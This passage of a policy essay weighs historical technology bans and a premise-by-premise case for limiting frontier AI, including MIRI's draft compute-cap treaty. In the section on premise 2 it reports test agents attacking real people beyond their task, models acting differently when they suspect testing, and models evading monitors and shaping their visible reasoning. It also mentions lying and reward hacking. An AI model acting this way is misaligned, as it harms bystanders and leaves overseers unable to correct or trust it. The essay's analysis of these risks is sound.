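Scientists had less success with a related technology, heritable changes to the genes of human embryos. *Trust in Science* describes how they followed the pattern of the 1970s, with informal discussions, a published call for a ban and then a conference. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui nevertheless announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

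### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced offensive biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the destruction of American stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons, has no end date, and now has 188 member states. States that gave up biological weapons still had nuclear or conventional weapons to rely on.

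The convention does not provide for inspections. Governments meet, exchange information and can raise suspicions with each other. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the United States rejected one proposed verification method because it might expose companies' confidential information.

The Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention from the start but ran a huge secret biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts that Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate, and that Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only thirteen years later. Kanadjan Alibekov, a former senior official of the programme, defected in 1992. According to *Nuclear blindness*, the United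 States and Britain were still openly challenging Russia about the programme in 1993, and Western experts had not been able to visit some of its military sites.

The Biological Weapons Convention's ban on making weapons, which is the part comparable to a limit on creating AI systems, failed in one of the two most powerful member states. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that there has been no documented biological attack by one state on another in the convention's 50 years, but that is a record of restraint in using the weapons.

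### Nuclear weapons

The Baruch Plan, an American proposal from 1946, would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international agency, but the United Nations never adopted it. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), one lesson Boudreaux and colleagues draw for AI is that a plan locking in one country's lead won't look fair to its rivals.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, let five states keep their nuclear weapons, while the other members promised not to acquire any. In return, those members could get help with civilian nuclear power, and many also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects their facilities and reports violations to the UN Security Council, but it can't punish violators itself.

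The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has mostly held. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Matthijs Maas's Verfassungsblog essay *Paths Untaken* (2022) counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned.

Iran shows how a violation can unfold. An opposition group revealed the country's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and inspectors confirmed only afterwards that Iran had broken its obligations. After years of sanctions, Iran agreed in 2015 to limits and closer monitoring. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and brought back sanctions. Wasil and colleagues recount that Iran continued to comply at first and then gradually stopped.

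### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974 scientists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and air conditioners, might be destroying the ozone layer. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), governments responded by signing the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and it took effect in 1989. Rich countries then phased out most CFC production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010, with no plan to bring it back.

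Unlike the other precedents, the ban on CFCs ended a large and profitable business. Manufacturers could switch to other chemicals that did the same job, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also credits scientific consensus and financial help for developing countries for its success. Governments report their own production, but atmospheric measurements provide an independent check. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

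*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a 2023 proposal to ban large training runs outside a single international institution, cites this phase-out and the one for leaded petrol as precedents. In both cases, however, a safer substitute did nearly the same job.

### How frontier AI compares

The table rates each case on four features that should make a limit easier to maintain. The ratings are rough judgements.

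| Case | Few producers | Visible facilities | Weak commercial demand | Substitutes | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Yes | No | At first | Partly | Yes, for seven months |
| Human reproductive cloning | Fairly few | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Biological weapons | Fairly few | No | Yes | Yes, for states | Not the ban on making them |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | Yes | Mostly | Yes, but strong military demand | Partly | Mostly |
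| CFCs | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes | Almost entirely |
| **Frontier AI** | Yes, for now | Yes, for large training runs | No | For some uses | |

Five cases can't prove a rule, but they suggest how the features interact. Weak commercial demand isn't enough for a limit to hold if a government wants the technology and nobody can check whether it is complying. A good substitute can overcome strong commercial demand, as it did with CFCs. Where demand is strong and substitutes are poor, as with nuclear weapons, a limit depends much more on whether inspectors can see what is going on.

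Frontier AI does well on the number of producers, though for any fixed level of capability this advantage will shrink as training gets cheaper.

Violations of a limit on creating new AI systems would also be fairly easy to detect, but only while dangerous systems remain unbuilt. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a plan to gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that would make the limits easier to evade. Under this plan, people could continue to run existing models freely. But if someone had already created a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would also have to watch every small cluster capable of running it.

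Commercial demand is the biggest obstacle to giving up AI. Maas observes that past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff, and yielded nothing profitable to sell along the way. AI companies can sell each new model while they work on the next. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that competition therefore undermines voluntary slowdowns, and that treaties face serious enforcement problems.

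Some uses of new AI systems have substitutes. A hospital might do well with a narrow diagnostic system, and an office with an older chatbot. But a company that wants a system that can do most kinds of work has no substitute. A government that fears falling behind a rival doesn't have one either, unless it can be confident that the rival has stopped too.

People have still occasionally resisted strong incentives to develop a technology. The research group AI Impacts keeps a list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, which includes geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. The group estimates the value forgone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. But those benefits would be spread across the world, while a company that builds a better AI model can charge for it. Maas adds that people tend to forget technologies nobody built, and so underestimate how often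 restraint has worked. His examples, which include weather control and enormous nuclear bombs, are mostly specific projects, so they are better precedents for giving up a branch of AI than for giving up AI as a whole.

### Where the analogies fail

Frontier AI most resembles nuclear weapons on these features, and Al Ramiah and colleagues count nuclear non-proliferation among the strongest precedents for binding limits on AI. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly stopped other countries from catching up with the nuclear powers, while a limit on frontier AI would have to stop the leaders, who have the most to lose. The START treaties restricted the two largest nuclear powers, with inspections and satellite monitoring, but they only reduced stocks of a weapon that both already had. Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023.

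AI has one advantage here. Nobody has yet built superintelligence, so a ban on it wouldn't require anyone to disarm.

Joy noted that military and civilian nuclear work were fairly easy to tell apart, and that radioactivity helped inspectors. But the same AI chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one. Chemical weapons may be a better comparison, because their inspectors also have to distinguish banned work from ordinary industry. These inspectors can visit any member state, yet Syria used chemical weapons after joining the ban.

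Some bans can also withstand more cheating than others. A factory that secretly makes CFCs delays the recovery of the ozone layer a little, but the phase-out remains worthwhile. If a single superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe, one successful violation might defeat the purpose of a ban, as Merkle argued. A ban that delayed such a system could still be valuable, but only if people used the time to make it safer. There may also be less time to agree on a ban for AI. Fifteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the start of the Montreal Protocol, and AI is developing much faster.

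Recombinant DNA is the strongest precedent against giving up a technology permanently. Scientists stopped when they knew little, then relaxed the rules as they learned that the danger was small. If they had given it up for good in 1974, there would have been no genetically engineered insulin, and they might never have found out that their fears were exaggerated. But they were able to test those fears on weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories. AI researchers can study smaller models in a similar way, but they don't know how well the results will apply to a system much more capable than any they have tested.

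## The argument for not building, premise by premise

Precedents show that people sometimes manage to hold a technology back. They can't show that AI is a technology worth holding back. For that, supporters of limiting creation need an argument about AI itself, and theirs has five premises:

1. Some AI systems now within reach could do irreversible harm.
2. Developers cannot yet reliably make such systems safe, or predict before training what a system will be able to do.
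3. Preventing a dangerous system is easier than containing one that exists.
4. The time gained by waiting is worth more than the benefits delayed.
5. Governments or companies can enforce the limit.

If all five premises are true, nobody should build these systems, at least for now. The argument doesn't apply to harmless AI, and it supports a pause or moratorium better than relinquishment, because premise 2 is about what developers can't *yet* do. People can accept some premises and reject others. Someone who doubts only premise 3 would want strict controls on finished models, while someone who doubts only premise 4 might want to build the systems despite believing the danger is real.

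### Premise 1: some systems within reach could do irreversible harm

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists economic upheaval, wars, large cyberattacks and new biological weapons as AI catastrophes that humanity could probably survive. Its drafters, who work at MIRI, worry more about AI systems capable enough to take control away from people permanently. Such systems might cause human extinction, either by acting to stop people from building rival systems or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival.

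Whether such systems are within reach depends partly on trends in AI capabilities. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Another year at that pace would bring the figure to roughly 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. These are mostly software tasks, and a model that succeeds half the time would be an unreliable employee. It would still be useful to someone trying to break into a power company's network, who can try again after a failure.

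Software also matters here because AI research is itself largely software work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusual access to the company to examine how much its own models were speeding up its research. According to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main result is that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the difference. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

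Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

Estimates of the harm's likelihood are weaker still. In a 2023 survey that the treaty's drafters cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20% that year, and Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10% to 25%. These are opinions about slightly different events, and there is no record of past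 cases to check them against. They do show that the worry is common among people who know the technology well, including some who are building it.

Sceptics have two main replies. One is that the trend covers only some abilities. Developers improve models at coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, which a computer can check. This is much harder when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new line of research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor wasn't surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks, and said researchers need to do much more work to understand why.

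This objection weakens the case for expecting recursive self-improvement soon, and perhaps for expecting a takeover, which would presumably require much judgment. It is a weaker objection to concerns about misuse. A program can check whether an attack on a computer has worked, so some dangerous skills are among those improving fastest.

The other reply is that superintelligence may never arrive, and could be beaten if it did. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) argues that people should worry more about malevolent organisations that combine humans with very capable specialised software, since these already exist. It also points out that a superintelligence would need physical equipment, which takes time to make however clever the designer is. People could use that time to frustrate its plans, and could gain more by limiting the tools within its reach.

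The first half of that reply is less convincing than it was. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that what he calls powerful AI was likely if scaling continued for another year or two. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but METR's measurements point the same way. The second half is more convincing and is a good reason to invest in defences, but it helps only if people notice that something is wrong while there is still time to act.

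Premise 1 is only that some systems *could* do irreversible harm, which is hard to reject. The treaty's drafters think a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. The comparison is fair but limited, because engineers can estimate a reactor's failure rate from its parts, and nobody can do that for a superintelligence.

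### Premise 2: developers can't yet make them safe, or know in advance what they will do

A model's behaviour emerges from training, and people can only partly interpret the resulting weights, so a developer who finds a fault can't look up the faulty instruction and correct it. The treaty's drafters point to unsolved problems that look much easier than controlling a superintelligence. Users can still write prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and models sometimes lie to users or find loopholes that earn a high score without doing the task.

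Two incidents in July 2026 gave the premise more concrete support. In one, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was measuring how well AI agents, models that work through long tasks with little supervision, could carry out cyberattacks. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs they took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. The other incident involved OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, the public model repository, and METR published an investigation of it in August.

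AISI says its own incident did no harm. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By October it had resumed most of the paused evaluations. Optimists can fairly read this as oversight working. But when AISI replayed the scenario and told the model, one of Anthropic's, that its target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks didn't fall. Newer Anthropic models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement would hold in a situation they believed was real.

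If developers can't guarantee good behaviour, the next best thing is to catch bad behaviour in time. The usual method is to have a second model read an agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent produces as it plans. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this is getting more difficult. Models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told them to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (sealed-off test environments), recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. AISI had warned in May that oversight might weaken in this way. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some of the properties the researchers track weakened faster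 than they had expected.

So safety is at least not obviously keeping pace with capability. The evidence is more mixed for the second half of the premise, which is about prediction. According to *The Closing Window*, nobody knows what a system will be able to do before someone trains it, or how to measure whether it could set off dangerous AI development by itself. But supporters rely on METR's smooth trend for premise 1, so in premise 2 they can claim that capabilities are unpredictable only in some respects. The trend gives a fair idea of how long a software task next year's models will manage. It doesn't show whether a particular model will be able to guide someone through making a pathogen, or hide its intentions from a monitor, which a regulator would want to know before training starts.

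The most influential person on the other side is Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, built the model in AISI's test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he argues that the chance of disaster from AI depends on what people do and is not fixed. In his view, careful training and better tools for looking inside a model make loss of control less likely, tested safeguards make misuse less likely, and well-built AI can help defend against carelessly built AI. With the right choices, he writes, "we can make [the risks] very small". He calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes that safe AI is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible.

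Amodei wants developers to slow down during what he considers the most dangerous part of AI development. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already delayed some training.

Mowshowitz replied two days later in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He agrees that carelessness makes the risks much worse, and even that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but he objects that Amodei merely asserts the rest of his case. Competent engineering and moderate caution, he argues, may be enough for a chatbot but far too little for a superintelligence. He also thinks that Anthropic, by competing at the frontier to set a good example, encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence too.

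Amodei is surely right that the risk isn't fixed, but showing that good choices reduce it doesn't show that they make it very small. Careful practice might cut a 20% chance of catastrophe to 5%, which would be a great achievement but still leave a terrifying risk. His own estimate of 10% to 25% fits his optimism only if he expects some people to choose badly, in which case one company's care protects the world from only part of the danger. AISI, which has no product to sell, states that "Alignment is not solved". Premise 2 is well supported as of December 2026, but how long it will stay true is much less certain, and the value of waiting depends on that.

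### Premise 3: preventing a system is easier than containing it

As *The Closing Window* points out, a frontier model that took up to 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few, so inspectors could police training much more easily than they could police use.

Even a government that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model would struggle to prove it to a rival. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also produces many copies, since developers run instances of a model on different chips and save its state at intervals. Even with perfect records of these copies, someone might extract the weights by physically attacking the hardware, which would be easier for the developer than for any outsider.

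Securing one model also doesn't keep its abilities scarce for long. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Even if a company secures its own model perfectly, anyone may be able to download a similar one within months. This is a reason to act before the first such model exists, but it also means that a limit has to apply to the developers who follow as well as to the leading one.

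The best objection comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks the right time to stop is after the system exists. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he divides safety work into phases. Before AGI is built, researchers have only weaker systems and theories to work with, so progress is moderate. Once they have AGI, they can study it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. He expects very fast progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for perhaps a year, then several slower years, and finally a long period of basic research. On these assumptions, developers should build AGI quickly and then wait briefly before deploying it fully.

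If Bostrom is right, a limit on creation puts the delay at the wrong stage, because it keeps researchers in the phase where they learn slowly. The recombinant DNA precedent supports his view, since biologists learned through experiments, not by waiting, that they had little to fear.

A weakness of Bostrom's plan is that it needs containment to work when people understand the system least. The agents in AISI's incident got out of bounds during a test meant to study dangerous abilities. AISI had chosen to give them internet access, and a laboratory could choose not to. But a model able to do AI research could be dangerous without any outside connection, because its owner could use it to build a successor. The owner would also be under heavy pressure to cut the pause short. Bostrom himself says safety tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

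The case for premise 3 is therefore strong where states have to verify each other's conduct, but weaker as a claim about how researchers learn. It would fail altogether if smaller models taught researchers almost nothing about larger ones. It also depends on current training requirements. The compute needed to train a model to a given capability keeps falling, by up to 60-fold a year on the highest estimate that *The Closing Window* cites, and at some point a dangerous model might need no more hardware to train than to run.

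### Premise 4: the time gained is worth more than the benefits delayed

Even a dangerous technology may be worth having soon. Bostrom lists what a well-behaved superintelligence might bring: cures for all diseases, therapies that reverse ageing, and help in avoiding wars and countering new weapons. Meanwhile, about 170,000 people die every day. He argues that a person with severe heart disease may rationally choose a risky operation because doing nothing is also dangerous. The treaty's drafters accept that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, hurting industry and financial markets, and creating some openings for authoritarian power, but they think the alternative is worse.

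A simple inequality shows what each side has to believe. Waiting pays if

fall in the probability of catastrophe × value at stake > years of delay × yearly cost of delay

Suppose that a five-year delay would let researchers reduce the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 7%. The gain is 3% of the value at stake, whatever that value is. Waiting is worthwhile if each year of delay loses less than 0.6% of the same value. For example, a loss of 0.5% a year adds up to 2.5% over five years, which is less than the gain, but a loss of 1% a year adds up to 5%, which is more.

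The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on how much is lost with each year of delay, which depends on whose interests count. If we count only people alive today, the deaths that Bostrom cites come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If a successful superintelligence would have saved all of those people from the first day and given them the same long lives as everyone else, each year of delay loses about 0.75% of the value at stake, and the five-year wait in the example is not worthwhile. If it would have saved only half of them in those years, the wait is worthwhile. The lower figure seems more realistic, since new treatments need trials and take time to reach most of the world.

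| Who or what counts | Yearly cost, as a share of the value at stake | Cost of five years | Is a 3% gain enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First illustrative figure | 0.5% | 2.5% | Yes |
| Second illustrative figure | 1% | 5% | No |
| People alive today, if AI would prevent every death | About 0.75% | About 3.8% | No |
| People alive today, if AI would prevent half of deaths | About 0.38% | About 1.9% | Yes |
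| All future generations, over a billion years | 0.0000001% | 0.0000005% | Yes, by an enormous margin |

Bostrom's 2026 models support launching sooner. In the simplest one, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, assuming their death rate would then stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once increases life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk of catastrophe below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%. This model compares only launching now with never launching, but in other models Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time.

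In those models, delay usually helps only if the initial risk is high and safety work is reducing it. If safety isn't improving, waiting only postpones the risk, and if it is improving very fast, a short wait captures most of the gain. The best wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. It also depends heavily on assumptions about value. In the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, launching as soon as possible is best if the chance of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by 1% of itself each year. Discounting future years by 3% annually makes the best wait 29 years. If life after success is also twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again, and if extra years matter less to people who already have many, the best wait is about four years.

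One assumption in Bostrom's model shifts its results towards shorter delays. To give people an average of 40 more years to live, the model assigns everyone the same 2.5% risk of death each year. That is more than three times the actual rate of about 0.75%, because most people alive today will die decades from now. The difference evens out over long delays but matters a lot for short ones. With a 20% risk of catastrophe that falls by a tenth each year, the basic timing model gives an optimal wait of eight months. With a death rate of 0.75%, the same formula gives about eleven years, or somewhat less after allowing for an ageing population.

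Bostrom's better point is that when safety tests can reveal something about a system, a fixed launch date is worse than a rule that allows a launch after repeated passes and postpones it after failures. Supporters of limits could accept this without accepting anything else in the paper. This is a reason to prefer a limit that ends when developers meet a condition over one that runs for five years.

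Some gambling can be rational in other models too. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the danger of deploying too early against the other dangers people face while they wait, and its author was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more risk. This is a problem for leaving the decision to a few executives or heads of government, who may have a personal interest in moving sooner than everyone else would choose.

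#### If future generations count

All of these calculations change if people who don't yet exist matter as much as people who do, as Bostrom himself had argued more than twenty years earlier. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) calculates how many people could live around the stars of the local supercluster of galaxies. Even on its most conservative assumptions, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. Avoiding a catastrophe still matters far more than hurrying, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses only a minute fraction of the total, whereas a catastrophe loses all of it. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

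By that standard, the three-point reduction in the example would justify waiting 30 million years, and the choice between 0.5% and 1% a year no longer matters. Bostrom also recognized in 2003 that the answer would be different for someone who cares only about existing people, who would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrived. In his 2026 paper, he works out this second view and leaves the first for another time. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they address different moral questions.

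Readers have sometimes conflated the questions. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström treats the 2026 paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent, and objects that the paper counts only people alive today. In the forum discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic predicts that people will quote the surgery comparison as a general argument for speed. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replies that he wouldn't endorse the paper's moral view all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view. The paper says that it doesn't imply any particular policy.

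Counting future generations doesn't settle the question in favour of waiting, however. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a superintelligence could also protect people from other dangers, such as engineered pathogens or advanced nanotechnology. Delay prolongs exposure to these dangers, so it reduces the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others. In the paper's worked example, the risk from other threats to humanity's survival would have to reach about 0.6% a year to cancel the gain from delay, assuming superintelligence would have removed those threats completely. That is a high figure, but nobody knows the true one. McAleese adds that war or an overhang could make AI itself more dangerous after a delay.

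A temporary limit might also become permanent. Bostrom's 2003 definition of an existential catastrophe includes anything that permanently and drastically curtails the potential of intelligent life, and permanently giving up superintelligence might qualify. If a five-year pause had a 3% chance of never ending, and humanity could not fulfil its potential without superintelligence, the pause would do as much harm as good. People who care most about the distant future therefore have the strongest reason to wait, but also a strong reason to oppose giving up superintelligence permanently.

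*The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* disputes that utilitarians should accept the moral argument for delay, which holds that the loss of all future generations would outweigh anything people alive now would have to give up. Utilitarians count wellbeing, whoever has it, so if AI systems replaced humanity and went on to live flourishing lives, a utilitarian might not regard the future as lost. Most people would, because they care about human beings in particular or doubt that such systems would feel anything. The case for delay therefore depends on those beliefs, as well as on weighing future lives against present sacrifices.

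Premise 4 is easy to accept for people who give real weight to future generations, as long as the delay makes AI safer and eventually ends. If only people alive today count, it is a close call, with reasonable estimates on both sides. On any moral view, a five-year delay would be wasted if nobody learned how to make AI safer during it, because the risk would not fall from 10% to 7%.

### Premise 5: someone can enforce the limit

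The first four premises show at most that the world would be better off if nobody built certain systems for a while. They don't show that a government should forbid building them, because a ban that people evade may be worse than no ban. Bostrom shares Kurzweil's worry that the work would pass to less responsible people, and he raises other concerns. An exemption for national security could push the work into military laboratories, where outsiders see less and the emphasis is on destructive uses. Or the authorities might enforce the limit too effectively and keep the surveillance they built to do it.

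The most familiar objection to limiting creation, that rivals will not stop, applies only to this premise and not to the other four. Someone can think superintelligence is very dangerous and still conclude that holding back alone would achieve nothing. Supporters need to answer the objection separately for each form of the limit, since officials would have to count chips to enforce a compute cap, test models for a capability ban, and inspect another country's data centres for a treaty.

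## Limits on training compute, chips and data centres

Officials can apply a compute cap before a model exists. A developer has to choose the model's size and the amount of training data in advance, because those choices determine the bill for chips and electricity. An inspector who knows both figures can estimate the training compute before the run starts. Nobody can estimate a model's abilities that early, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes limits on compute as a second choice to limits on capabilities. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer compute to capability tests because a test can reveal only the dangers that somebody thought to look for.

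Large amounts of computing power are also hard to obtain in secret. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to make them. A government that wants to know who could train a frontier model can start by asking a handful of suppliers.

Compute is only a proxy for danger. It works because, among models built with similar methods, those trained with more compute are usually more capable. Al Ramiah and colleagues also considered the speed of a cluster's memory and of the links between its chips. Both affect how well the cluster can train a large model, but are too complicated and variable to serve as a clear trigger for a pause.

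### Counting the operations

For a language model, a simple rule of thumb gives the compute used in pretraining:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

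DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The treaty proposal puts the training compute of a model with 671 billion parameters at 3 × 10²⁴ operations. An official who counted all the parameters would get about 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times too much, so a law has to specify that only the active parameters count.

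The rule of thumb doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers, but the draft treaty counts it as training too. Because chips work faster with less precise numbers, the treaty counts either the actual number of operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower the total by switching formats.

### What MIRI's draft treaty would forbid

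MIRI published the draft in November 2025. Article I forbids states from developing superintelligence, which Article II defines as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a model against that definition. The treaty therefore presumes that anyone who trains a model above the treaty's compute limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove the developer's intent.

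Article IV sets the limits. The last column of the table is based on the drafters' assumption that chips run at half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers.

| Training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exemptions | More than two years |
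| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden | More than ten weeks |

In the monitored band, a developer must hand over the training code, give inspectors supervised access to all the data, and use only techniques from an approved list. The treaty's technical body can exempt work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above the ceiling.

Article V would require any cluster of more than 16 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility. The stated reasons for this limit are that 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed it by accident, and that a developer with an undeclared cluster of the permitted size would need two years to reach the ceiling on training compute. Under Article VI, the treaty's executive council could also limit the number of AI chips that factories make each year, to stop a country from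 stockpiling them before it withdraws.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with about 940 times as much compute as the ceiling allows. The drafters set the ceiling slightly below the compute then used to train models near the frontier. They wanted a margin because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and they call their numbers best guesses.

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling, and anyone can download many of them. The drafters accept that no treaty could stop people from using these models, and try only to prevent large changes to them. They would limit further training to 10²³ FLOP, which is about one ten-thousandth of the compute originally used to train a model the size of GPT-6 Astra. Because the limit applies to each run, the parties would need a further rule to stop a developer from splitting a large job into many small ones,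 particularly if each stayed below 10²² FLOP and needed no approval.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), written for the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, proposed the same ceiling of 10²⁴. Miotti described it as roughly the size of ChatGPT and based it partly on a 1998 forecast of when computers would match the human brain, which is weak support for a global law. Companies between a lower "danger threshold" and the ceiling would have to produce evidence that their systems were safe. A single international laboratory could continue the research above the ceiling. MIRI's draft has no such laboratory at the start, though its drafters mention a globally monitored project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions.

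Al Ramiah and colleagues focus more on how to enforce a ceiling than on where to set it. Under their "Compute Pause Button", a chip might stop working unless its owner renewed a licence, or it might connect only to a fixed set of other chips, so that nobody could assemble a large cluster from small ones. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms aren't ready. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that versions able to withstand a hostile state would take two to five years to develop, so it relies at first on inspectors inside the data centres.

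### How better methods erode a fixed ceiling

MIRI assumes that methods improve threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve about nine times as much when MIRI published its draft as when Miotti proposed the same number, and about 27 times as much by December 2026.

Estimates of the yearly improvement vary widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts it at about 1.6-fold when the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed, which excludes any gains from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the improvement is probably several-fold and may be tenfold or more, but notes that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, based on how fast the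 least compute needed to reach each level of an intelligence index has fallen.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until a run at 10²⁴ FLOP matches GPT-6 Astra | Years until a run at 10²² FLOP matches one at 10²⁴ today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 14.6 | 9.8 |
| MIRI's treaty drafters | 3-fold | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| Epoch AI, high end | 10-fold | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| MIRI, highest estimate | 60-fold | 1.7 | 1.1 |

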